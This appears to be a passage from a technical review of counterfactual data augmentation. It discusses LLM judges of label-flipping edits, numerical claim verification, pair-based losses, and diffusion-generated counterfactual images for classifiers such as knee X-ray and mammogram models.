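Many developers now ask a language model to label the edits, often the same model that wrote them. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges agree with humans. It defines the label flipping rate as the share of edits that change the correct label, rather than a classifier's prediction, and a perfect judge would report exactly that share.

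Five language models wrote edits with two methods for three datasets: news topics, film reviews and sentence pairs. Fifteen models judged the edits. A judge could be the generator itself, a model from the same family, a model with the generator's architecture trained on a stronger model's output, or an unrelated model with or without finetuning on the dataset. The researchers also recruited 90 native English speakers, who labelled 45 edits for each combination of generator, method and dataset. At least two people read each edit.

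Unrelated models without finetuning came closest to the human rates and were the best match 2.17 times as often as the worst. For unrelated models finetuned on the dataset, the ratio was 0.54, although these were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. On ordinary news items, for example, BERT scored 95% and the unfinetuned Phi4 scored 80%.

The rates for one generator, a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters prompted by FIZLE, show how large the differences can be:

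| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| Phi4, unrelated and not finetuned | 67% | 93% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, same family | 62% | 84% | 71% |
| BERT, finetuned on the dataset | 31% | 87% | 60% |

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that finetuning on the dataset, or sharing an architecture with the generator, biases a judge. A related explanation fits the news results. A finetuned judge learns the shortcuts in the original data, and an edited text may keep the words those shortcuts depend on. If a baseball player's name appeared only in sports stories during finetuning, the judge may still label a story "sports" after the rest of it has been changed to cover the stock market. A judge that wasn't finetuned has had less chance to learn that shortcut. The study did not test either explanation separately.

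Even the best judge's flipping rate differed from the human rate by an average of 22.8 points. For the generator in the table, the models counted too few label changes in news items and sentence pairs and too many in film reviews, so a developer could not correct the errors by adding a fixed amount.

The human answers are not a perfect standard either. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet for sentence pairs, the annotators judged that 100% of the 450 edits had flipped the label, across all five generators and both methods, which is hard to believe given how often the same models failed elsewhere. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. The instructions may also have confused them, because they described the texts as "explanations" and the task as simulating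 a model's behaviour.

Comparing rates also hides disagreements about individual edits. If people think edits 1 to 30 out of 45 changed the label, and a judge picks edits 16 to 45, both rates are 67%, but the people and the judge disagree about 30 of the 45 edits. A developer who wants to discard failed edits needs a judge that is right about each one.

The judges' labels had mixed effects in training. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues finetuned BERT on 500 originals, with or without an edited copy of each. Adding the edited copies raised accuracy on ordinary news items from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, depending on the generator and judge, though some of the gain may come from having more data. The highest score came with labels from a finetuned judge, the kind that agreed least with people. Such a judge has already been trained on the dataset, so its labels may give BERT extra information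 from that training.

BERT trained without edits scored 30.7% on edited news items with human labels, and adding edits to its training data lowered that score for all 35 combinations of generator and judge. On edited film reviews, adding edits raised accuracy for all 35 combinations, from 51.6% to as much as 60.0%. The researchers conclude that judges whose labels agree more with human labels produce better training data, but the correlation was moderate for news, at 0.41, and weak for the other two datasets.

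They also conclude that an automatic pipeline still needs human oversight. Reading a sample is a quick way to start, but it gives only a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels. If a developer reads 100 edits and finds 20 wrong labels, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. The developer's 100 labels could then train a pairwise labeller, as in the experiments by Balashankar and colleagues.

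## How should edited examples be mixed into finetuning?

A developer who has edited examples with trustworthy labels must still decide how many of each kind to include and whether to train on them with the ordinary loss. In a recent fact-checking experiment, accuracy on claims with falsified numbers ranged from 9% to 99%, depending on which versions of the same claims were in the training set.

### Claims with altered numbers

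Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, trained language models to read a claim containing a number, compare it with a passage of evidence, and answer "true" or "false". The claims come from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims with evidence. Aarnes and Setty edited the number in the claim and left the evidence alone. They used six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example | Label of an edited true claim |
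|---|---|---|
| Numeration | "3.5%" becomes "three point five percent" or "thirty-five percent" | True or false |
| Approximation | "50 years" becomes "about 50 years" or "about 5 years" | True or false |
| Range | "30 million" becomes "25–35 million" or "10–15 million" | True or false |
| Random | "12 points" becomes "47 points" | False |
| Negation | "5%" becomes "-5%" | False |
| Masking | "3.5%" becomes "####" | False |

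The first three kinds produce label-preserving and label-changing edits that look alike. The other three only turn true claims false. Claims that were false to begin with stay false after every edit in the data.

Masking is unusual because removing a claim's number makes the claim uncheckable, not false. Labeling such claims "false" is a convention that a model can learn only from examples.

The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Aarnes and Setty finetuned it on different mixtures, usually with one original for each edited claim. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four groups of test claims.

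| Training set | Original, true | Edited, still true | Edited to be false | Original, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 86.4 | 84.9 | 62.8 | 94.3 |
| Originals only | 95.8 | 95.8 | 8.7 | 96.7 |
| Originals and all edits | 93.2 | 91.4 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| All edits, no originals | 94.7 | 94.5 | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| All except masking | 93.6 | 94.1 | 79.1 | 96.1 |
| All except numeration | 93.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 96.7 |
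| All except approximation | 91.7 | 81.8 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| Originals and random edits | 94.7 | 58.9 | 80.6 | 95.0 |

After finetuning on originals alone, the model still called more than 90% of true claims true when their numbers had been falsified, while the model without finetuning caught most of these changes. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary finetuning teaches a model to confirm a claim's wording without checking it. The model may also have learned to ignore the claim and judge only the evidence. The evidence passages have a median length of 535 words, and although the researchers removed the verdict summaries, the model may be able to tell from the tone whether the writer was debunking something. Testing the model on evidence without claims would settle whether it relies on the evidence alone.

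Adding all the edits fixed the problem and barely reduced accuracy on the original claims. For true and false claims combined, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.1%, a difference of three claims out of 879.

Aarnes and Setty also argue that the originals, not the edits, make the model less accurate on true claims, because accuracy on these rose when they left the originals out. The evidence is thin. On original true claims, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, or four claims, in a single training run. It rose at least as much when they kept the originals and left out random edits (to 95.8%) or ranges (to 96.2%). Leaving out the originals also lowered accuracy on false claims, so accuracy on all original claims fell slightly, to 95.2%. And the training set without originals still contained claims, such as those with "three point five percent", that differ from an original only in how the number is written.

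### Edits that the model has not seen

Leaving one kind of edit out of training at a time shows how far the training generalises. The next table compares accuracy on each omitted kind with the accuracy after training on all six.

| Omitted edit | Edited to be false: no finetuning | All six | Omitted | Edited, still true: all six | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 85.1 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 54.0 |
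| Range | 82.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 93.2 | 65.8 |
| Random | 87.0 | 99.5 | 94.0 | – | – |
| Negation | 27.3 | 98.1 | 67.3 | – | – |
| Numeration | 69.6 | 96.3 | 62.0 | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| Masking | 8.9 | 100.0 | 13.4 | – | – |

The model could spot false approximations, ranges and random numbers without having trained on them. It only partly learned negation, and it did not learn to check numbers written as words. It also failed on masking, as one would expect, because masking is an arbitrary convention.

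The two columns on the right show why a developer should keep approximations in the training data, although Aarnes and Setty call them redundant. A model that had never trained on claims with an added "about" rejected nearly half of the true ones. A model trained without ranges rejected a third of the true ranges. The model trained on originals and random edits did worse still, accepting only 18% of true ranges. Random edits always make a true claim false, so that model had apparently learned to reject any number in an unfamiliar form.

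If a training set contains label-changing edits of some form, it should also contain label-preserving edits of the same form. Otherwise, the form itself becomes a spurious feature.

The model finetuned on all six edits might also be detecting signs of editing. Aarnes and Setty argue against this because finetuning raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, but by only 2.9 points when it was more than 100% away, although large changes should be the easiest to recognise as edits. But the model without finetuning already scored 96.7% on the largest changes, so it had little room to improve. Finetuning removed 88% of the errors on the largest changes and 62% on the smallest, which reverses the pattern. The 91.4% accuracy on edited claims that were still true is better evidence against detection of edits, because a model that treated every edited claim as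 false would have failed on them.

### Smaller and larger models

When finetuned on all the edits, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters caught about 88% of the falsified claims, and those with four and eight billion caught 98%. Without finetuning, the 32-billion-parameter version caught 67.9%, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 74%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

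Much of this gap comes from the masked claims, on which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17%. Without them, the average weighted by number of test claims is about 87% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 88% for Gemini, 82% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 97% for the finetuned eight-billion-parameter model. The smallest finetuned model drops to 85%, slightly below the two commercial models. Finetuning on edits still gives the eight-billion-parameter model a clear advantage over the commercial models, but of about ten points rather than 24.

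The finetuning method also mattered. The results above come from QLoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the network. When Aarnes and Setty instead trained only 20 vectors placed before the input, the eight-billion-parameter model caught 35.8% of the falsified claims, fewer than it caught without finetuning.

### Spanish claims and revised evidence

The model trained on English edits also did better on Spanish claims, where accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.4%. This is weak evidence of improvement, because always answering "false" would score 95.8%. On true claims that an edit had made false, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 97.1%, but the baseline is unreliable because it excludes the three quarters of those claims for which the model without finetuning gave no usable answer. Accuracy on edited claims that were still true rose only from 79.0% to 79.6%. On a second English collection,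 finetuning did not measurably change accuracy where both models gave a usable answer. However, the finetuned model always gave one, while the model without finetuning failed to on 37.5% of the examples.

A harder test changes the evidence but not the claim. VitaminC pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an editor revised it. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 pairs in which changing a number reverses the verdict.

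| Training data | VitaminC accuracy (%) | Both versions right (%) | QuanTemp accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 91.0 | 84.3 | – |
| QuanTemp, edited claims | 78.4 | 54.4 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC, revised evidence | 98.0 | 96.6 | 80.9 |
| Both | 98.3 | 97.1 | 98.2 |

Training on edited claims made the model much worse at handling revised evidence. It accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had learned from the edited claims to check whether two numbers roughly match. That works when a falsified number is far from the true one, but fails when a claim sets a limit. A prompt that explained the mistake recovered only about half of the loss. Training on both datasets solved the problem, although that training set was twice as large.

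Removing duplicates from the training data can break up paired examples. Aarnes and Setty's software removed training examples that repeated a claim. Both members of a VitaminC pair contain the same claim, so this rule would have cut 16,000 examples to 7,987 and broken up nearly every pair. They changed the rule to remove an example only if both its claim and its label matched another example's.

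### How many originals for each edit?

Because Aarnes and Setty kept the ratio of originals to edits at one to one in most runs, their results do not show which ratio is best. The linear model of incomplete edits offers some guidance. In that model, training on originals alone leaves the classifier using spurious features, while training on pairs makes it ignore unedited robust ones. Fan and colleagues show that a weighted average of the two classifiers can come closer to the ideal than either. The best weight for the classifier trained on originals is

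λ = u/(u + s),

where u is the squared strength of the unedited robust features and s that of the spurious ones. If the edits cover half of the robust signal and the spurious features are as strong as all the robust ones together, λ is 1/3. The angle between the classifier's weights and the ideal ones then falls from 45° to 35°.

Adding originals that have no edited partner should have a similar effect to raising λ. The formula suggests adding many of them when editors change only a little of the evidence, and few when the dataset has strong spurious features. Joshi and He's experiments are consistent with this, since narrow edits stopped doing much harm once they made up only a tenth of the training set.

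### Changing one opinion and keeping the rest

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a single edit can provide both a label-changing and a label-preserving example. In the review "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull," replacing "lasts all day" with "drains quickly" changes the battery's label from positive to negative, while the screen's label stays negative.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* presents a program, CAVE-ABSA, that makes such edits and discards those that fail its checks. The checks cover the target opinion, the other opinions, fluency, similarity to the original and contradictions such as "poor and smooth". The paper compares its edits with those from three simpler generators:

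| Training data | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Counterfactual pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With word-list substitutions | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| With edits to a graph of the sentence's meaning | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| With unchecked rewrites by a language model | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| With CAVE-ABSA edits | 88.4 | 74.6 |

The word-list substitutions produced contradictions in 47% of the edits that passed the filter, compared with 5% for CAVE-ABSA. This may explain why the substitutions slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

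The 11.8-point gain on counterfactual pairs probably overstates the gain in robustness. The researchers used pairs generated by CAVE-ABSA to test existing classifiers, and the test pairs in this comparison appear to be of the same kind. If so, they resemble the training edits in style and have passed the same checks. Classifiers trained on the other programs' edits did not have this advantage, and the best of them gained 5.9 points. Test pairs written by people would show how much of CAVE-ABSA's lead remains without it. The 1.2-point gain on ordinary reviews does not have this problem, but the comparison lacks a size-matched control.

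### Losses that use the pair

All the experiments so far in this section treat edited examples as ordinary training examples. If x has label y and its edited copy x′ has label y′, their training loss is the sum of −log p(y | x) and −log p(y′ | x′), as for two unrelated texts. No term in the loss compares x with x′, although the difference between them shows which words decide the label.

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel proposed using that difference in 2020. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, describe their method, gradient supervision, as aligning the classifier's gradient with the vector between the two inputs. In symbols, let v = x′ − x, with both inputs represented as lists of numbers, and let g be the gradient at x of the model's score for the label y′. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the input would raise that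 score most. The extra loss is

1 − (g · v)/(‖g‖ ‖v‖),

which is zero when g and v point the same way.

Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to a review's verdict and its genre, and an edit changes only the verdict. The cosine of the angle between g and v is then 0.71, and the loss is 0.29. Moving all the weight to the verdict brings the loss to zero. But the loss would also reduce the weight on any robust feature that the editor left unchanged, so it may make a classifier rely even more on the edited words.

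Fan and colleagues wanted to prevent that over-reliance, and added two constraints to the ordinary loss L_P:

L = L_P + αL_IRM + βL_OCD.

The first, L_IRM, uses an existing method called invariant risk minimisation. It treats the originals and the edits as two environments E, and multiplies the output of the model M by a number ω, fixed at 1:

L_IRM = Σ ‖∇_ω R_E(ω · M)‖², evaluated at ω = 1,

where R_E is the prediction loss in environment E. The penalty is large if scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in either environment. A model that relies on "horror" would benefit from larger outputs on the originals, where the word predicts a bad review, and from smaller ones on the edits, where it predicts a good one.

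The second constraint concerns the model's internal representation of each text. Fan and colleagues split it into a part that affects the predicted label and a remainder, h⊥, that does not. For each pair they add

L_OCD = ‖h⊥ − h′⊥‖²,

which pulls the two remainders together. The reasoning is that an edit should change only what matters for the label.

The first constraint may not solve the problem it was designed for. The penalty affects a robust word that the editor leaves in place just as it affects "horror", so it does not push the model to rely on the robust word rather than the spurious one. The method did improve accuracy, but possibly for another reason, such as general protection against overfitting.

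### Pulling similar texts together

*SALAD* (2025) adds a contrastive loss, which acts on the distances between texts in the model's internal representation. Each seed x gets two companions. One, x⁻, is a label-changing edit by GPT-4o-mini. The other, x⁺, is a label-preserving copy in which a marker for unknown words replaces a few unimportant words, such as "for" or "the". To find out which parts of speech are unimportant, the researchers remove one at a time from the data and check whether accuracy falls. In its usual form, the loss for one seed is

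max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + m),

where d is the distance between two representations and m is a margin. It reaches zero once the label-changing edit is farther from the seed than the label-preserving copy by at least m. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 to x⁺ and 2.5 to x⁻, the loss is 0.5. A weight sets the balance between this loss and the ordinary one.

The next table compares both methods with plain mixing of the same label-changing edits, using average accuracy (%) on data from other sources. "No edits" means training on the seeds alone.

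| Method and model | Edits | No edits | Plain mixing | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, BERT | Reviews, by people | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| Fan and colleagues, RoBERTa | Reviews, by people | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Fan and colleagues, RoBERTa | Reviews, first program | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Fan and colleagues, RoBERTa | Reviews, second program | 90.3 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, RoBERTa | Sentence pairs, by people | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
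| *SALAD*, RoBERTa-large | Reviews, by GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 |
| *SALAD*, RoBERTa-large | Sentence pairs, by GPT-4o-mini | 73.6 | 68.8 | 74.5 |

The extra losses improved results in every row, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. The largest gains came where plain mixing had made results worse, and mostly reversed that decline. With edits by either program, RoBERTa was still less accurate than when trained without edits. On sentence pairs, *SALAD* gained 5.7 points over plain mixing but only 0.9 over the seeds alone. A special loss adds one to three points when the edits are good, but a developer with poor edits may do better to improve or discard them.

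*SALAD*'s gain also has two possible sources, since it both changes the loss and adds label-preserving copies. The copies may account for a good part of the gain. In the same experiments, an older method that randomly swaps in synonyms and inserts, deletes and reorders words, while keeping every label, averaged 90.4% on outside reviews with the ordinary loss. That is slightly higher than the average from plain mixing of GPT-4o-mini's label-changing edits. On human-edited posts in a sexism detection test, however, the random edits lowered accuracy from 49% to 38%, while *SALAD* raised it to 88%.

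### Training against the model's own counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues use counterfactuals in the sense common in research on explanations. Their data is mostly tabular, such as the records of loan applicants. During training, a search starts from a real example and changes it step by step until the model predicts a chosen target class. For instance, if the model rejects an applicant, the search may lower the applicant's debt until the model approves the loan.

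The new prediction may be wrong, so adding the altered applicant to the data with the label "approved", as plain mixing would, might teach the model a mistake. Counterfactual training uses such examples differently. Let s(x, y) be the model's raw score for class y, x⁺ a real example of the target class y⁺, and x′ the altered example. The loss is

L = L_P + λ₁[s(x′, y⁺) − s(x⁺, y⁺)] + λ₂L_adv + λ₃L_reg.

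The bracket contrasts completed altered examples with real ones. It lowers the target score of the altered example and raises that of the real one, and the two effects balance once the altered examples resemble real ones. The term L_adv uses examples from early in the same search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount ε, and trains the model to keep their *original* label, treating these small changes as label-preserving edits. The last term keeps the scores from growing too large.

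On nine datasets, four of them artificial, Altmeyer and colleagues' method reduced the average distance between the altered examples and real members of the target class by 15.6%. The models also withstood adversarial changes to their inputs much better than ordinarily trained ones, whose accuracy in some cases fell almost to zero. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was mostly unaffected but dropped substantially on one credit dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary training and partial versions of their own loss, so its gain over plain mixing is unknown.

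The method also lets a developer name a feature that the model should rely on less. The program copies the altered example's value for that feature into the real example, so the two match on it and the bracket doesn't train the model to use it. When age was the protected feature, a measure of the model's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0 on credit-card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on another credit dataset. Protecting age also doesn't stop the model from using other features that reveal it.

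### Several rounds of editing

A developer can also improve the edits themselves between rounds of finetuning. Plyler and Chi first use a model to select the one sentence in a review that best predicts the label. Their program replaces that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, and they train a new model on the original and edited reviews. The new model should select better sentences because the edits weaken the link between spurious sentences and the label. It then edits the original reviews rather than the edited copies, so that mistakes from the first round do not accumulate.

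The share of reviews in which the model picks the wrong sentence in one round affects its error rate in the next. Plyler and Chi prove for a simplified case that the error keeps falling if it starts low enough and the model has enough data. In one simulation, the smell of a beer matches the label in 90% of reviews and its taste in 85%, and the model chooses between them after seeing 35 examples. At first, it wrongly chooses taste about 27% of the time. By a rough calculation that assumes a wrong edit reverses the taste sentence, the error falls to about 3% after one round of editing and close to zero after two.

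If the first model picks taste in more than about 55% of the reviews, by the same calculation, each round instead strengthens taste and weakens smell until the model predicts smell from taste alone. Plyler and Chi report that repeated rounds outperformed the other methods they tested on all eight of their datasets, six written by people and two by a language model. They measured how well the selected sentences matched those human annotators had marked. A developer could use the same check before the first round by marking the right sentence in a small sample of reviews and counting how often the model picks it.

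## What do counterfactual examples do for image classifiers?

Plyler and Chi's program could cut a sentence out of one review and paste it into another. Images have no such units, because a single pixel means little and objects blend into their surroundings. Researchers therefore mostly make counterfactual images with generative models, which learn from a collection of images how to produce new ones. The largest gains have come on artificial tasks with a strong spurious feature. Bender, Delzer and colleagues raised a classifier's accuracy on one such task from 51% to 95% (*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, 2025). Gains on X-rays and mammograms have been smaller, usually a few points or less.

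### Which image edits change the label?

| Edit | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Covering or replacing a patch | A grey square hides part of a dog | Usually stays |
| Exchanging the background | A cow moves from a pasture to a beach | Stays |
| Filling in a masked region | Healthy tissue replaces a tumour | Changes if the region held the evidence |
| Moving the image towards another class | A program alters a face until the classifier predicts "smiling" | Unknown until someone checks |

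Patch edits are the simplest. CutOut hides random patches, and CutMix replaces a region with one from another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a patch of cat covers 30% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 70% dog and 30% cat. In both methods the patches are chosen without regard to their content, so CutOut may hide the dog's head and keep the label.

The other three edits require a way to separate the object from the rest of the image, or a model that can generate content that wasn't in the image.

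### Recombining shape, texture and background

An early generator for this purpose came from Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*. They trained one network to draw an object's outline, one its texture and one the background, and combined the results with the formula

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where m is a mask that is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, f is the texture, b is the background and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each network receives its own class label, so the program can draw an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry in an underwater scene. A classifier that should go by shape gets the label "ostrich".

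Sauer and Geiger first tested this on handwritten digits whose colours or textures depended on the digit in the training data but were random in the test data. On the textured version, adding the recombined images raised test accuracy from 10.1%, no better than guessing, to 85.7%. Adding generated images that kept the usual combinations gave only 10.4%, so the improvement came from the recombination, not from having more images.

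On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the recombined images lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 74.0%. A second test used photographs with exchanged backgrounds:

| Training data | Background from the same class (%) | Background from a random class (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| Photographs and recombined images | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |

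The classifier relied less on backgrounds and the gap shrank by 4 points, but 2.8 of those points came from lower accuracy where the background was helpful. Training only on photographs with random backgrounds narrowed the gap to 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.6% to 73.3%. Sauer and Geiger suggest that the smaller training set may partly explain this drop.

Sauer and Geiger's method also needs a list of the relevant factors in advance. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) argues that this list is often unknown and that training a separate generator for each factor takes too much computation. Sauer and Geiger themselves note that many medical images have no clear division between object and background.

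### Letting the classifier steer the edit

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method by Bender, Delzer and colleagues, does not need such a list because it uses the classifier's own behaviour to find which features to change. It starts with a classifier that may rely on a spurious feature and edits each training image until the classifier's prediction changes. If the classifier has learned to recognise blond hair partly by whether the person is a woman, an edit meant to remove "blond" may turn a blond woman into a blond man.

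The edits come from a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. The program that steers it appeared in Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. For an image z that the classifier gives a positive score, the central step is

z ← z − γ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε).

The program adds noise to the image, removes it in repeated denoising steps, and uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to calculate how each pixel should change to lower the score. It then changes the image slightly in that direction. Because the calculation passes through the denoiser, it filters out most changes that would not look like part of a real image.

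After each step, the program resets parts of the image to their original pixels, which keeps the edit small. It stops when the real classifier changes its prediction. If it makes a second edit of the same image, it blocks the changes from the first so that the second reveals something else.

Bender and Herrmann's team removed these parts one at a time in a task called Squares. The classifier has to classify a small square as dark or bright, but the brightness of the background predicts the answer in nearly all the training images. The last column shows the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining on the edits.

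| Version of the program | Images whose prediction changed (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 93 |
| Without the diffusion model | 49 | 33 |
| Without resetting pixels | 100 | 69 |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2 | 0 |
| Without blocking earlier changes | 98 | 90 |

Without the diffusion model, many edits were adversarial: they exploited quirks of one classifier. Only 41% of the successful edits also changed the prediction of a second classifier trained to imitate the first, compared with 96% for the complete program. The smoothed copy matters because a classifier's score can rise and fall erratically between very similar images, and the search gets stuck in these small dips.

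### Who decides whether the change is real?

Once the prediction has changed, a judge compares the edited image with the original. If the person's hair is now dark, the edit is a "true" counterfactual. If the program produced a blond man, the edit is a "false" counterfactual, and the image goes into the training data with the label "blond".

Here, a true counterfactual is an edit that changes the label, and a false one is an edit that preserves it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues suggest at one point that both kinds go into the training data, but their algorithm adds only false counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender (2026) do the same in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They argue that true counterfactuals usually fall into groups that are already large. For example, a classifier that relies mainly on sex will seldom change its prediction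 because of hair alone, so most true counterfactuals of blond women are probably dark-haired men, who are already common in the data.

In most of the experiments, the judge was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes the results reproducible, but a developer who had such data could train on it directly. In practice, the judge would be a human expert, who would have to review 4,000 edited images under the 2026 study's settings of four edits for each of 1,000 images.

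Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared four judges on a version of Squares with a weaker spurious correlation. The oracle improved the classifier most, but a person also improved it, as did a program given the locations of the relevant pixels. A judge that accepted edits at random reduced its accuracy to chance, which shows that the benefit depends on correct labels and not on the extra images.

### Results against ordinary augmentation

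Four of the five main tasks had 1,000 images each. In each class, 98% of the images had the same value of the spurious feature, which left ten images in each of the two rare groups. One of these tasks was Squares. The other three were to recognise smiles, where the spurious feature was the opacity of a watermark; blond hair, where it was sex; and cancer in tissue slides, where it was the hospital's colouring. The fifth task used 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, the structures that hold egg cells. A follicle's stage depends on the layers of cells inside it, but its size usually predicts the stage.

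The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and spurious feature, so rare groups count as much as common ones. These results come from unedited test images, unlike the heart-signal study's image results.

| Method | Squares (%) | Smiles (%) | Blond hair (%) | Tissue (%) | Follicles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary diffusion augmentation | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
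| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Penalising sensitivity to the spurious feature | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Judged counterexamples | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Ordinary diffusion augmentation used the same diffusion model but did not target the classifier's weaknesses. It helped with smiles and slightly with squares. Its other three scores match the uncorrected classifier's to the decimal, possibly because the selection procedure kept the original classifier. Either way, realistic variations of the images did little to correct for the spurious features.

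The comparison with the third and fourth methods is less clear. Bender, Delzer and colleagues point out that those methods received perfect information about which images contained the spurious feature, while their own method needed none. But their method used the oracle, which contains much the same information in another form.

Delzer and Bender's later study reports many of the same scores, so it is only partly a new test. But on follicles, the uncorrected classifier scored 72.5% instead of 65.9%, and retraining the last layer gave 82.7% instead of 73.3%. This reduces the counterexamples' lead over last-layer retraining, which takes much less work, from 10.6 points to 1.2.

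Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one group. On tissue slides, counterexamples raised accuracy on the worst group from 9.2% to 45.9%, while penalising the spurious feature raised it to 68.7%. In a variant where only one of the four groups was rare, the counterexamples left average accuracy at 75.4% but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

As with text, better pretraining reduced the benefit. On tissue slides, a classifier trained from scratch gained 23.4 points, while two classifiers built on UNI, a large model pretrained on such images, gained only 2.7 and 4.6.

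### Knee X-rays labelled by the classifier itself

What happens without an independent judge? Wang, Ru and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation*, studied classifiers that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 (none) through 1 (doubtful) to 4 (severe). Their program moves an X-ray towards a neighbouring grade in the compressed representation used by a diffusion model. At each step, the direction is

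(1 − λ)v_manifold + λv_boundary,

plus some random noise. The first vector points towards more realistic X-rays. The second points towards a higher probability of the new grade according to a classifier whose parameters stay fixed, and λ sets the balance. The program saves ten images along the way, cleans each of them up with 50 denoising steps, and labels them according to the fixed classifier's probabilities.

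Wang, Ru and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier to tell neighbouring grades apart, using two large collections of X-rays. These are averages over the six, before and after augmentation:

| Grades compared | First collection (%) | Second collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 64.4 → 64.9 | 62.3 → 62.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 71.9 → 74.5 | 70.0 → 72.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 88.3 → 89.3 | 87.3 → 88.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 88.3 → 89.3 | 88.4 → 89.3 |

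Accuracy rose slightly in 47 of the 48 comparisons. The program added ten edited images for every original, but the study had no control training set of the same size.

Augmentation hardly improved the separation of grade 0 from grade 1. Wang, Ru and colleagues see this as a strength, because even experts disagree about the doubtful grade and the method did not create an artificial boundary. But the classifiers may have learned very little about this distinction. In the first collection, 68% of the X-rays with grade 0 or 1 have grade 0. If the test set had the same mix, always answering "0" would have beaten five of the six classifiers, with or without augmentation.

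Wang, Ru and colleagues also ask how a classifier can learn from examples that it labelled itself, which they call the self-correction paradox. They answer that the program changes an image the classifier is uncertain about until it is a clear example of the new grade. This works if the classifier is uncertain about the right features. If it associates a higher grade with some quirk of the X-ray machine, the program may strengthen the quirk, leave the joint unchanged and record the higher grade. Bender, Delzer and colleagues' judge would classify that image as a false counterfactual and restore its old label, but Wang, Ru and colleagues' program adds the image and its false association to the training data.

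### Mammograms with the lesions removed

Human annotations can determine a counterfactual's label before the image is edited. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, used mammograms on which radiologists had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms and used it to fill in the boxes. At every denoising step, the program restored the original tissue outside the box, so the new tissue had to fit its surroundings and nothing else changed. They labeled the edited copy "healthy".

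This added 1,410 images to a training set of 16,000. Garcia and colleagues finetuned four classifiers with and without them:

| Classifier | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | AUC (%) | Recall at 80% specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 63.5 → 68.1 | 82.6 → 78.2 | 80.3 → 80.2 | 65.9 → 66.5 |
| ViT | 63.1 → 63.7 | 81.6 → 81.7 | 77.8 → 78.4 | 63.7 → 65.0 |
| Mammo-CLIP | 69.0 → 70.7 | 85.2 → 83.8 | 84.6 → 84.8 | 73.7 → 74.7 |
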